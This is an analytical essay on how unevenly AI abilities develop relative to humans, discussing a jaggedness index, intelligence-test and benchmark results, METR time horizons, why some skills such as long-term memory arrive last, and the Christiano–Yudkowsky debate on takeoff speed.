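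Developers commonly connect a model to a search engine to make up for its unreliable recall. Khoja and Hiscott report that GPT-5, without internet access, gave false answers to more than 30 percent of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of very specific facts. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that search conceals two separate weaknesses: the model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it doesn't build up a record of its own experience. A search engine helps with the first, but it can't find what the model and its user worked out in an earlier conversation unless someone wrote it down.

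How much these workarounds raise the capability floor depends on how long the task takes. A long context window may be a good substitute for memory on a task that takes an afternoon, and an evaluator who accepts it would give GPT-5 a memory score above zero. The same evaluator would have to lower that score to nearly zero for a task that takes three months.

### The jaggedness index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a measure in human SDs. (Morris was also the first author of the paper on levels of AGI.) For each task *i*, they subtract the human average μᵢ from the model's score xᵢ, divide by the human standard deviation σᵢ, and cut off any result beyond a limit C in either direction:

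z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ))

With C = 3, a model that is 8 SD above people counts as +3. The jaggedness index J is the SD of these clipped scores across N tasks:

J = √( (1/N) Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² )

Here z̄′ is the average clipped score. J is zero for a model that is equally far above people, or equally far below them, at everything, and J can't exceed C.

Their example uses two tests. AIME 2025 is a mathematics contest with 15 questions, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles.

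| | Human average | Human SD | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (out of 15) | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| Visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |
| Mathematics, in SDs | | | +1.99 | +2.29 |
| Visual puzzles, in SDs | | | −1.02 | +0.47 |
| Average | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| J | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between Gemini's scores on them. That distance shrank from 3.0 SD to 1.8 SD in one generation. Gemini's performance became more even as it improved, because it gained much more on the puzzles than on mathematics. Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration of the method and don't endorse these particular tests. Two tasks are too few to support a claim about Gemini's abilities in general.

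The example also compares the models with two different groups of people. The human mathematics scores come from contest entrants, whom the paper treats as experts, while the human puzzle scores come from a broader group. Most adults would answer few or none of the contest questions correctly, so both models would probably reach the limit of +3 in mathematics if compared with ordinary adults. J would then be 2.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.3 for Gemini 3 Pro.

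Both tests also have a maximum score, +2.50 SD in mathematics and +1.57 SD on the puzzles, so a model with full marks on both would have a J of 0.47. As models approach full marks, J must approach 0.47, even if their underlying abilities are moving further apart.

The two-task example is also a small test of the model of the last threshold. If all abilities grow equally fast, the mean surplus at the last threshold will equal a system's present average minus its present lowest score. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, that predicts 0.49 − (−1.02), or about 1.5 SD. Gemini 3 Pro is above the human average on both tests, so it has already passed the last threshold for these two tasks. If both scores rose steadily from one model to the next, visual puzzles reached the human average about two thirds of the way through, when mathematics stood at about +2.2 SD, giving a mean surplus of 1.1 SD. This is lower than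 predicted because visual puzzles, the weaker ability, improved faster, and mathematics had little room left on its scale.

### What the clipping hides

Morris and colleagues have good reasons to clip the scores. Without clipping, a single very large advantage would dominate the index, and a task that no human can do would have a human SD of zero and therefore an infinite score. They acknowledge that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a meaningful threshold, such as the 99th percentile (2.3 SD) or the 99.9th (3.1 SD). They also mention a method based on medians, which is less sensitive to extreme values.

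But clipping hides how far an ability is above +3 SD. A chess program that no human can beat gets +3, the same as a player who is better than 739 people in 740. The invented system's five abilities each grow 0.5 SD a year. In 2031 they are at +4.5, +3.5, +3, +2 and 0, and their true SD is 1.5. Clipping changes the scores to +3, +3, +3, +2 and 0, which lowers J to 1.2. By 2037 the weakest ability is at +3 and the strongest at +7.5. Every clipped score is then +3, so J is zero and the system counts as perfectly smooth, although the gaps between its abilities have not changed.

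J is useful for tracking a system whose scores are mostly within the human range. The unclipped scores are better for estimating a surplus, as long as the tests are hard enough to produce them.

### How uneven people are

Because no one is equally good at everything, Morris and colleagues compare models with group averages and call a model smooth if its strengths and weaknesses follow the group's pattern. An individual person therefore has a J above zero. If all tests correlate equally and the first component accounts for a share *s* of the variance in people's scores, a typical person's J is about √(1 − s). Psychologists usually find that *s* is between 40 and 60 percent, which gives a J between 0.6 and 0.8.

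A person's J varies more when it is computed from only two tests. If people's scores on the mathematics contest and the visual puzzles had a correlation of 0.5, about one person in 14 would be at least as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro, and about one in 380 would be at least as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro. By this rough estimate, Gemini 3 Pro's two scores are no more unusual than those of a person who is very good at mathematics and average at visual puzzles.

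People's abilities are uneven too, but within limits. Someone who is excellent at mathematics can still remember last week. Most of the gaps that make models hard to compare with people are in abilities like this kind of memory, which nearly every adult has and the model almost entirely lacks.

### An intelligence test for people

Psychologists have better human data than most AI researchers. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave six models parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the most widely used intelligence test for adults. Trained clinical psychologists marked the answers. The test's scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation (SD) of 15, so they convert directly into SDs above or below the average adult.

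| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +2.4 | +3.3 | −3.3 |
| GPT-4o | +2.7 | +3.3 | −2.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | +0.9 | +2.6 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +2.7 | +3.0 | −3.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | +2.5 | +3.3 | −3.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +3.0 | +3.0 | −1.3 |

Verbal comprehension includes defining words and answering questions about the world. The working memory tasks include mental arithmetic and repeating lists of digits. Perceptual reasoning consists of visual puzzles, such as saying what is missing from a picture. The researchers left out tasks that require hands, such as copying symbols with a pencil, so they could not calculate a processing speed score.

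These models are much more uneven than almost any person. GPT-4o scores about 6 SD higher in working memory than in perceptual reasoning, and the true gap could be larger because several scores are at the limits of the scale. On the clipped index, J is 2.7 for GPT-4o and 2.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the newest of the six. If all three of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abilities had then improved equally fast until perceptual reasoning reached the human average, the mean surplus would have been 2.8 SD, or 2.0 SD if only perceptual reasoning had improved.

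All six models date from 2024 or earlier. To assess newer models, the researchers wrote nine harder tests of a similar kind and gave them to six generations of Google's Gemini. Scores are percentages of correct answers. The working memory row shows the average of four tests.

| Test | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 96 | 98 | 99 |
| Algebra puzzles in words | 46 | 90 | 97 |
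| Working memory | 54 | 97 | 100 |
| Algebra puzzles in pictures | 31 | 69 | 97 |
| Completing visual patterns | 29 | 62 | 80 |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53 | 63 | 80 |

The latest results from Galatzer-Levy and colleagues weaken their suggestion that current methods may be leading to a specialised rather than a general intelligence. They emphasise how much faster reasoning improved in words than in pictures. But on two sets of algebra puzzles with the same mathematical structure, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 33 points higher on the version in words, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21 points higher, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly the same on both. They also describe the ability to make sense of a picture as largely stagnant. That is no longer the obvious description, because scores for finding the missing part rose from 63 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 80 percent with Gemini 3.1 Pro,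 although the test had only 49 pictures and the margins of error for the two scores overlap.

### Smoother or more uneven

Across all nine tests, the SD of Gemini's scores fell from 19 percentage points to 8. That looks like a model becoming smoother, but four of the nine scores are now at 100 percent and can't rise any further. The odds of a correct answer have no such ceiling, and they tell a different story for the three picture tests. From the first Gemini to the last, the odds rose about 85-fold for algebra, tenfold for patterns and only threefold for missing parts. The three scores are closer together than before in percentage points, and more than twice as far apart on a logarithmic scale of odds. (The algebra result depends on a single wrong answer out of 39, but with two wrong answers the odds would still have spread out.)

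Neither scale measures distance from people, because Galatzer-Levy and colleagues didn't give the new tests to a human sample. For working memory, it is easy to guess how people would compare. Tests for people stop at lists of eight or nine items, while the new ones go up to 1,600, and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked out the correct list every time. If picking out lists counts as one ability, the model's lead over people is far larger than a scale capped at 3 SD could record.

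So the weaknesses in vision that made the models of 2024 look odd have shrunk greatly, at least on tests like these, while some of their strengths have risen past the top of the scale. A model can become more even within the human range while becoming more uneven overall. Krakauer's finding that models have begun to specialise also doesn't settle whether they are becoming more uneven relative to people, since it involves no human scores.

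Morris and colleagues expect the frontier of AI abilities to remain jagged. They also allow that unevenness may be only a stage of development, and that a sufficiently advanced system could direct its own learning at whatever it was worst at until no relative weakness remained. The effect on the size of the surplus depends on when a system acquires this skill. A system that could remove its own deficits before it was general would reach the last threshold sooner and with a smaller surplus. If only a superintelligent system could do this, the surplus at the last threshold would not change.

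### Time horizons in different fields

METR's time horizons offer a different way to compare abilities. To estimate a horizon, METR's researchers fit an S-shaped curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(β log₂(h/t))

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the system's horizon, meaning the task length at which it has a 50 percent chance of success, and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With β at 0.6, the average on METR's own tasks, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. For multiple-choice tests, the formula includes an allowance for lucky guesses.

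In July 2025, METR applied this to nine existing benchmarks:

- Science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming and software tasks all had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months.
- Operating a computer through its screen had a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter, or about one to two and a half minutes if software stood at 100 minutes. It was growing at a similar rate.
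- Tesla's self-driving software was improving much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months.
- For answering questions about videos, a horizon made little sense, because longer videos were hardly any harder. Models were already right more than half the time about videos an hour long.

If two horizons double equally fast, the shorter one stays behind by a fixed number of months. A horizon 40 to 100 times shorter is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind, or about two years at four months per doubling, which is also METR's estimate. If computer use were the last skill to reach its threshold, software skills would have had about two more years to grow by then. Their surplus would be 1 SD at a growth rate of 0.5 SD a year, or about 3 SD at the faster rate suggested by the Remote Labor Index.

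Unequal growth has a larger effect. If software horizons double every four months, they grow eightfold in a year, while Tesla's self-driving horizon grows by half, so the ratio between them increases more than fivefold each year. In this case, the model with equal growth rates underestimates the surplus. The Tesla figure is based on distances between driver takeovers, which owners report to a tracking website. METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead, so the figure may not represent the best self-driving software.

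METR warns that all of these estimates are noisy. Many of the benchmarks lack measured human times, and for some of them METR had only a model's overall percentage and had to assume the value of β. Some horizons are also longer than any task in the benchmark. The benchmarks barely test the main skills of management and nursing, the most common well-paid occupations in the United States, and researchers may tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. METR had too little data on fields with short horizons to say whether they would catch up or stagnate, and it noted that the date of full automation would probably depend on the last skills to arrive.

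Since then, most of the new data has covered software. Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take people about five hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an early 2026 essay by a METR employee. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) puts the best horizons of 2026 above ten hours. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an online post, reports that horizons have grown tenfold each year since 2024, which would mean doubling about every three and a half months.

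The measurements are becoming less reliable as the horizons grow. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) added longer tasks, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Since May 2026, METR has warned that results above 16 hours are unreliable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-estimates the horizons with other statistical models and treats the whole curve of success against task length as a fuller summary than the single length at which a model succeeds half the time.

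There is no equally recent comparison between fields. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, from November 2026, still gives METR's 2025 ratio for computer use. The software horizon has grown several-fold since METR calculated that ratio, and without new figures for computer use there is no way to know whether the gap has changed.

### How the list and the tools change the answer

Morris and colleagues describe three kinds of list an evaluator could use. A list of cognitive abilities has perhaps ten to twenty entries and is easy to read, but it may leave out skills that people don't have. A list of practical skills is closer to what users care about, but it can be very long. One American database has 232 work activities, and a European one has about 14,000 skills. An evaluator could also list the tasks people give to AI, but that list would change whenever the economy did.

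The length of the list matters because averaging several tests into one score raises the lowest score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lowest score on the three parts of the Wechsler test is −1.3 SD, for perceptual reasoning. That part combines four kinds of puzzle, including balancing weights, where the model scored exactly average, and finding what is missing from a picture, where it scored −3 SD. Using the eleven individual tests as the list instead raises the predicted mean surplus from 2.8 SD to 4.0 SD for the same model.

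Some abilities are missing from every list in use. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in the available benchmarks for four of their ten faculties: metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They don't think existing tests are good enough to produce the profiles they propose, and are working with academics on new tests. A model's true weakest ability could be in any of these four faculties.

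Evaluators also disagree about whether to test models with tools. Morris and colleagues compare a model without tools to people without tools, which keeps the comparison simple, though they think measuring complete systems would also be valuable. METR generally gives its human contractors the same instructions and equipment as the AI agents. Burnell and colleagues, who would include built-in tools, concede that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a calculator made a person more intelligent.

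Khoja and Hiscott report that on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of visual patterns, the models of 2025 did worse than most people when shown the pictures. When given a written description of the same patterns, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. A system with a reliable tool for describing such pictures in words would therefore have no deficit on this test, even if its underlying model could not see any better.

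## What decides which abilities come early and which come last

The models of 2024 were very weak at visual puzzles and had no long-term memory. Since then, models have improved enormously at visual puzzles but much less at memory. Knowing why would help us estimate the surplus, which depends on how long the slowest ability takes to catch up. Each of the four common explanations of the order fails for some abilities.

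### Evolution

In the 1980s Hans Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer play draughts like an adult than to make it see and move like a one-year-old. The usual explanation of this observation, now called Moravec's paradox, is that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them so good at it that people don't notice how hard it is. Algebra is too recent for people to have evolved any talent for it, so a machine can exceed human ability at it more easily.

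This correctly predicts that chess would come decades before driving. It also fits a weakness of current models, which tend to persist with a plan that isn't working. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) point out in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that rodents and monkeys can work out that the rules of a task have changed and switch strategy.

Face recognition is an exception to Moravec's paradox. Primates have needed to recognise one another for a very long time, but machines learned to recognise faces well long before they could drive. Coey adds language and social understanding to the evolved skills at which AI has steadily caught up, and sees no reason for science to be different, since judgement and a sense for promising ideas probably helped our ancestors too. The evolutionary explanation is flexible, though, because the age of scientific judgement depends on whether it means running experiments,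 which is a few centuries old, or working out from tracks where an animal has gone, which is ancient.

### Training data

Mineault and colleagues argue instead that AI improves fastest where there is plenty of training data and good tests. Most of the data is text and images that people have produced. It records what people concluded, but seldom how they noticed a mistake or why they dropped a plan. They use the term "cognitive dark matter" for abilities that shape human behaviour but barely show up in such data.

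Abundant training data helps explain why AI learned to write and program early, since the internet is full of text and code. But AI can also master a skill without human data, as AlphaGo Zero did when it became better at Go than any human without studying any human games. Nor is abundant data always enough. There is more footage of falling objects than anyone could watch, yet the best models of 2025 could hardly tell physically possible events from impossible ones.

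Mineault and colleagues argue that developers neglect these abilities. They sorted the 37 benchmarks in the launch documents of three models from late 2025 and found that nearly all tested abilities where AI had already made partial progress, such as planning. Very few tested the "rarely explored" group, which includes empathy and lifelong learning. This evidence is partly circular, because developers are unlikely to test abilities that researchers have rarely explored.

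One of the exceptions, ARC-AGI-2, is more informative. It is a set of visual puzzles with unfamiliar rules, and Mineault and colleagues count it as a test of cognitive flexibility. OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Eighteen months later, in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). So AI reached a nearly full score on at least one test of a supposedly dark ability without the recordings of human thought that Mineault and colleagues want to collect.

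### Whether a computer can check the answer

Developers now train models largely by letting them attempt a problem many times and reinforcing whatever led to success. This is quick when a program can check the answer, as it can for a sum or a piece of code, but checking a business strategy might take years.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They note that most attempts to measure whether AI could automate AI research use checkable tasks, which would hide the gap. They regard AI as transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than any lack of ability.

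How easily a program can check answers only partly explains which abilities come early. It fits mathematics, where answers can be checked and models went from weak to outstanding in a few years. But AI could write well before it could do hard mathematics, even though no program can verify that a paragraph is good. The best models also still fail many visual puzzles whose answers are easy to check.

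Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. On a test of realistic legal work, GPT-5.4 could not complete a single task in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16 percent in November. In a New York Times quiz, readers preferred AI's writing to that of authors such as Ursula Le Guin more than half the time. Todd also reports that books with a substantial share of AI-written text bring in about 10 percent of book revenue, but this is weaker evidence because cheap books can sell without being good. Todd's explanation is that some tasks are easier to check than others, and that what a model learns on checkable tasks carries over to the rest. On this account, the harder-to-check skills are only a couple of years behind.

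As with computer use, a steady two-year lag in open-ended skills would mean a surplus of about 1 SD at a growth rate of 0.5 SD a year. If the lag is growing, the surplus will be larger. Neither essay settles whether it is. Kapoor and colleagues mainly cite one set of poor results, which can't show a trend. Todd shows that open-ended skills are improving, but checkable skills could be improving even faster.

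### Where developers put their effort

The fourth explanation is that abilities arrive when developers work on them. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Ethan Mollick says he thinks AI companies concentrate on whatever is holding their systems back. He calls such a problem a "reverse salient", a term from the historian Thomas Hughes, who noticed that the growth of electrical systems often stalled on one technical or social problem. Mollick gives the example of mathematics, which improved rapidly once it was an obvious barrier. Presentation slides are another example. Models could summarise a book for more than a year before they could make attractive slides from it, because they had to build each slide by writing code. Then Google's image generator became good enough to draw the whole slide as a picture.

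A lack of effort also explains some delays. Khoja and Hiscott suspected that models were poor at processing sound because large companies had other priorities, since a small start-up, Sesame AI, had much better voice models. But a lack of effort doesn't explain long-term memory, which is still missing even though the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all discussed it publicly in August 2025.

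If developers always work on the weakest ability, the abilities will reach human level closer together in time and the surplus will shrink. In the earlier five-ability example, the system improves by a total of 2.5 SD a year. In late 2025, its planning is 0.6 SD below human level and its learning on the job is 2.6 SD below. If developers could move all of that progress to these two abilities, both would reach human level in about 15 months. The mean surplus would then be 0.64 SD, which is close to the colleague picture, instead of 2.6 SD in 2031.

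This assumes that money can speed up the weakest ability. Suppose instead that learning on the job can't improve faster than 0.5 SD a year, whatever anyone spends, and developers put the rest of their effort into whichever of the other four abilities is lowest. Learning on the job still reaches human level in 2031 and the mean surplus is still 2.6 SD, but the other four abilities all end up 3.25 SD above human level, instead of between 2 and 4.5. So concentrating effort shrinks the surplus only if that effort speeds up the last ability.

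Companies may also have less reason to fix an AI's weakest ability than Mollick suggests. Coey observes that if a job is cheap to divide, a company can give the AI the parts it does well and leave the rest to people. The company can then profit from a very uneven system and has an incentive to redesign jobs around the gaps.

Mollick doesn't expect the gaps to disappear soon either. He thinks AI might become extremely capable without ever quite covering everything people do, unlike in a popular drawing by Tomas Pueyo, where AI's abilities grow until even the weak ones exceed human ability. Some gaps also have causes other than ability. In one study, GPT-4.1 reproduced and updated 12 systematic reviews of medical research in two days, about 12 years of work by the usual methods, and was more accurate than human reviewers. But it couldn't email researchers to ask for unpublished data, so a person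 still had to finish the reviews.

### Learning permanently from experience

In October 2025 Khoja and Hiscott sorted the gaps in GPT-5's abilities by what it would take to close them. They expected ordinary research and engineering to be enough for vision, hearing, speed, working memory and false answers. They thought only long-term memory needed a breakthrough, perhaps one about as big as the first reasoning models of 2024.

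A model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, normally stay fixed after release. Developers imitate learning by saving text for the model to read later. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) compares several ways to do this, such as keeping the whole conversation, having the model maintain its own notes, and updating a playbook after each task.

These substitutes have become quite good over short periods. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has 20 text games whose hidden rules a model could not know from its training. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion, but hard work doesn't. AI agents played each game five or ten times and could use what they had kept from earlier attempts. Between 21 and 30 college students also tried each game.

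| Player | Best score | Average score | Improvement from early to late attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Five best students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |

(Claude Code and OpenCode are programs that give a model tools and manage its records.)

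The best people scored higher than any agent, as Li and colleagues emphasise, but their 84.3 is an average of the best results in 20 games, probably by many different students. The leading agents beat the average of the top five, so they must have been well above the average student. If this test measured learning on the job, that ability would already have passed human level.

A few attempts at a text game are very different from months in a job. The *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to a job, with 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task has five assignments that build on one another, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of the assignments and finished all five in 23.3 percent of the tasks.

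These figures make the agent look worse than it is, since failing one assignment also counts as failing every later one in the task. An agent with a 76 percent chance of passing each assignment it reached would pass 47 percent of them overall and finish 25 percent of the tasks, which almost exactly matches the actual result. The failures may also come from a lack of professional skill rather than a failure to learn. *AhaBench* (2026) tries to separate the two by keeping a later test the same and varying the experience that comes before it. Experience helped some models, but all of them lost much of their gain when the hints were taken away.

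All the agents in these three tests had frozen weights, but there are early signs of an alternative. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Liu, 2026) gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights and its marked answers. The model edited the weights and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on new problems, and its accuracy kept rising over eight sessions. Smaller models in one family made no edits or damaged themselves. Google Research's *The sleep framework* also presents a method for retaining new knowledge.

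Whether progress looks gradual depends on how the system learns. Agents that learn by keeping records are improving steadily from one model to the next, but learning by changing the weights has been shown only in a few early demonstrations, with no trend to extrapolate. Khoja and Hiscott were right that this would be the hardest gap to close, and the breakthrough they hoped for hasn't yet reached the leading models.

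### Visual and spatial reasoning

Khoja and Hiscott expected vision to improve steadily, and it did. According to *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026), GPT-6 Astra has reached human performance in two-dimensional spatial reasoning, scoring 96 percent. All six models in the comparison matched or beat the human score on mathematical problems with pictures. The largest remaining gaps in visual reasoning were in problems that are mainly about logic.

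Khoja and Hiscott were less accurate about the cause of the remaining errors. In 2025 an engineer had enlarged some ARC puzzles without changing their logic, and the models did much worse, although a person would hardly notice the difference. Khoja and Hiscott inferred that the models reasoned well enough and were held back by poor vision. The newer results suggest that the models' vision has improved faster than their reasoning about what they see. *Visual Cipher Bench* (2026), a set of 40 long visual puzzles, shows the same pattern. GPT-6 Astra solved 80 percent of the puzzles that involve manipulating shapes and simulating the results. No model solved more than 13.3 percent in any of the other three categories, which cover logic, working out rules, and knowledge.

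Reasoning about parts of a scene that are out of sight was also difficult, at least for slightly older models. *StateSight* (2026) tested this with three increasingly hard tasks, and GPT-5.5's score fell from 59 percent on the first to 28 percent on the third. The scores of the 30 human participants fell much less. Yet the models and the people mostly struggled with the same items. Of the 19 items that people found easy, there were only five that both GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 failed.

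Different models also have different weaknesses. When *MarrBench* (2026) asked agents to outline the blocks of text on a page, Gemini 4 Argon scored 99 out of 100 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 18, although GPT-6.1 Sol was ahead on several other kinds of task. A weakness that one company has already fixed is unlikely to delay the first general system for long. Tools could also help. In a comparison on images of the retina, the best agent scored 18.8 and a specialised program scored 97.5, but an agent that could use such a program wouldn't need the skill itself.

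### Knowing one's limits and changing approach

Mineault and colleagues asked three models from late 2025 to write a small app with three chess positions in which the player could win in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code, but they often invented illegal positions. Claude Code had loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions, but it kept composing them by hand even after repeated complaints. A novice programmer might have struggled with the code but would probably have checked that the puzzles worked. Mineault and colleagues concede that newer models may not make this mistake.

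Mineault and colleagues also look for the weakness in METR's data on long tasks. If every minute of work carried the same risk of failure, the task length at which a system succeeds 80 percent of the time would be about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50 percent of the time (its time horizon). This was true of GPT-3. From GPT-4 onwards the ratio has been about a fifth, which means that the risk falls somewhat as the work goes on. The ratio stayed there while the time horizon grew 240-fold, from four minutes to 16 hours. For people, it is only about a twenty-fifth. By these curves, if a model and a person both succeeded at 80 percent of one-hour tasks, the model would succeed at 34 percent of ten-hour tasks and the person at 60 percent. Mineault and colleagues think people do better because they notice their errors and recover from them.

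But the human ratio of 0.04 may reflect poor performance on short tasks rather than impressive performance on long ones. The people in METR's data had a time horizon of about 90 minutes, so that ratio means they reached 80 percent success only on tasks of about four minutes. Some of METR's testers are known to have given up out of boredom. The ratio is therefore weak evidence that people are better at correcting themselves.

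*Learn2Play Bench* gives more direct evidence. In games that didn't change between attempts, agents repeated more of their earlier actions than the best students did. After a bad attempt, these students set a new personal best on the next one 33 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for agents. One agent failed a few times to make a more valuable gem, concluded that it was impossible, and went back to the recipes it knew.

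Knowing one's limits also includes admitting ignorance. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to reduce false answers, because Anthropic's models already gave far fewer of them than OpenAI's. A year later, the results depend heavily on the developer. Artificial Analysis found in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the figure at 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. The 4 percent shows that a company can train a leading model to guess rarely, but it doesn't prove good self-knowledge, because a model could also get a low figure by refusing too many questions. Progress on this ability seems to depend more on whether a developer chooses to pursue it than on steady improvement over time.

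### Judgement in open-ended work

Agents can now finish some long projects in the real world. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent built a simple iPhone app and published it in the App Store. It needed help only once, when it forgot where it had stored some credentials. But the goal was clear, and Apple decided whether the app was acceptable.

Agents do worse when they have to decide for themselves what counts as good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers, with six days and $3,000 worth of model use for each question. The agents did all the engineering without help. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and stopped with more than half the money unspent, and the researchers who wrote the original papers firmly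 rejected both results. These are the poor results that Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan cite. They come from only two papers, the reviewers knew that an AI had done the work, and the main agent used Claude Opus 4.8, which several newer models now outperform.

Models' judgement seems to improve gradually where researchers have tracked it. One benchmark asks models to rate more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety, and compares their ratings with experts' ratings. Todd reports steady progress over three years and extrapolates that models will match the experts in the first half of 2028. Todd accepts that conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills.

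### Physical skill

Three of the four explanations predict that physical skill will come late. It evolved over a very long time, and the internet lacks data on such things as how hard to grip an egg. Success at a physical task is often easy to check, but a robot has to practise in real time and can break things. Mineault and colleagues list motor coordination among the abilities with partial progress, and touch among those that AI researchers have rarely explored. They also note a teenager can learn to drive in about a dozen hours.

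Among physical skills, driving has the best data. METR estimated a doubling time of 20 months for Tesla's software. At that rate, a hundredfold improvement takes 11 years, compared with about two years for a skill that doubles every four months. This progress is gradual, but if a general system must also be able to drive and cook, it is slow enough for the system's other abilities to rise far above human level in the meantime. Most definitions avoid this by leaving out physical skills. If a forecaster includes them, they are the skills most likely to reach the required level last.

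## Whether the last missing skill works as a switch

An AI might know more chemistry than any chemist and read a thousand papers an hour, but forget each day's experiments overnight. It couldn't run a laboratory, so a human chemist would keep the records and decide what to try next. If engineers then gave it a lasting memory, all its strengths might become usable at once, as if someone had flipped a switch. Or not much might change, because the chemist was already using those strengths and the AI's memory had been improving for years.

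The surplus is the same either way. The difference is in how much more AI can get done once the last ability arrives.

### Whether generality comes early and weak

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues against the idea that the last missing skill works as a switch. In passages that Yudkowsky and Christiano quote, he objects to picturing weak AI as "some kind of handicapped human, with the handicap shrinking over time". On that picture, the handicap reaches zero one day and the AI can suddenly do everything. Christiano disagrees because designers try to make every system as useful as they can. If generality is very useful, they will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it. So generality should appear early, in systems that can attempt almost anything but do most of it badly.

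Language models fit this description. The first ones could attempt a poem, a contract or a computer program years before they were good at any of them. But their breadth was mostly a by-product of training on a lot of text, so it doesn't show that developers gave anything up to get it.

Learning from experience is a better test, because developers badly want it and still lack a full version. In the meantime they use clumsy substitutes such as saved notes and long context windows, as Christiano's argument predicts. The argument would fail if permanent learning required an idea that has no benefit until it is complete. Christiano considered such a "secret sauce" unlikely because he saw few cases of it in the history of technology.

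Yudkowsky found it "very plausibly true" that AI would first become general with a less sophisticated design than a chimpanzee's brain, but he denied that such a system would be weak in other ways. When our ancestors first developed general intelligence, they couldn't write code, do fast, exact arithmetic or inspect the contents of their own memories. A newly general AI might do all of these from its first day, and its developers could soon give it a hundred times as much computing power.

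Christiano's argument doesn't refute this reply, because "early and weak" describes the ability that arrives, not the abilities already there. But a weak version of the last ability also limits how far a system can use its other strengths. An agent that can keep track of a project for only an afternoon can use its superhuman programming for only an afternoon at a time. If that limit rises to a week and then a month, the programming becomes more valuable at each stage. The existing strengths make each improvement in the last ability more valuable, but they don't make the improvement sudden.

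### Chimpanzees and other precursors

Yudkowsky's main example of a switch is the human species. He says chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human "brain tech" but have had far less than 10 percent of the human effect on the world. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships.

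Christiano answers that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival, which takes skills that overlap only partly with those needed for science and technology. A few simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at science and technology, but there was little selection pressure for them. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department, then opens one and sees sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that cares about profit would not miss such an easy gain for long, and AI companies care a great deal about whether their products are useful.

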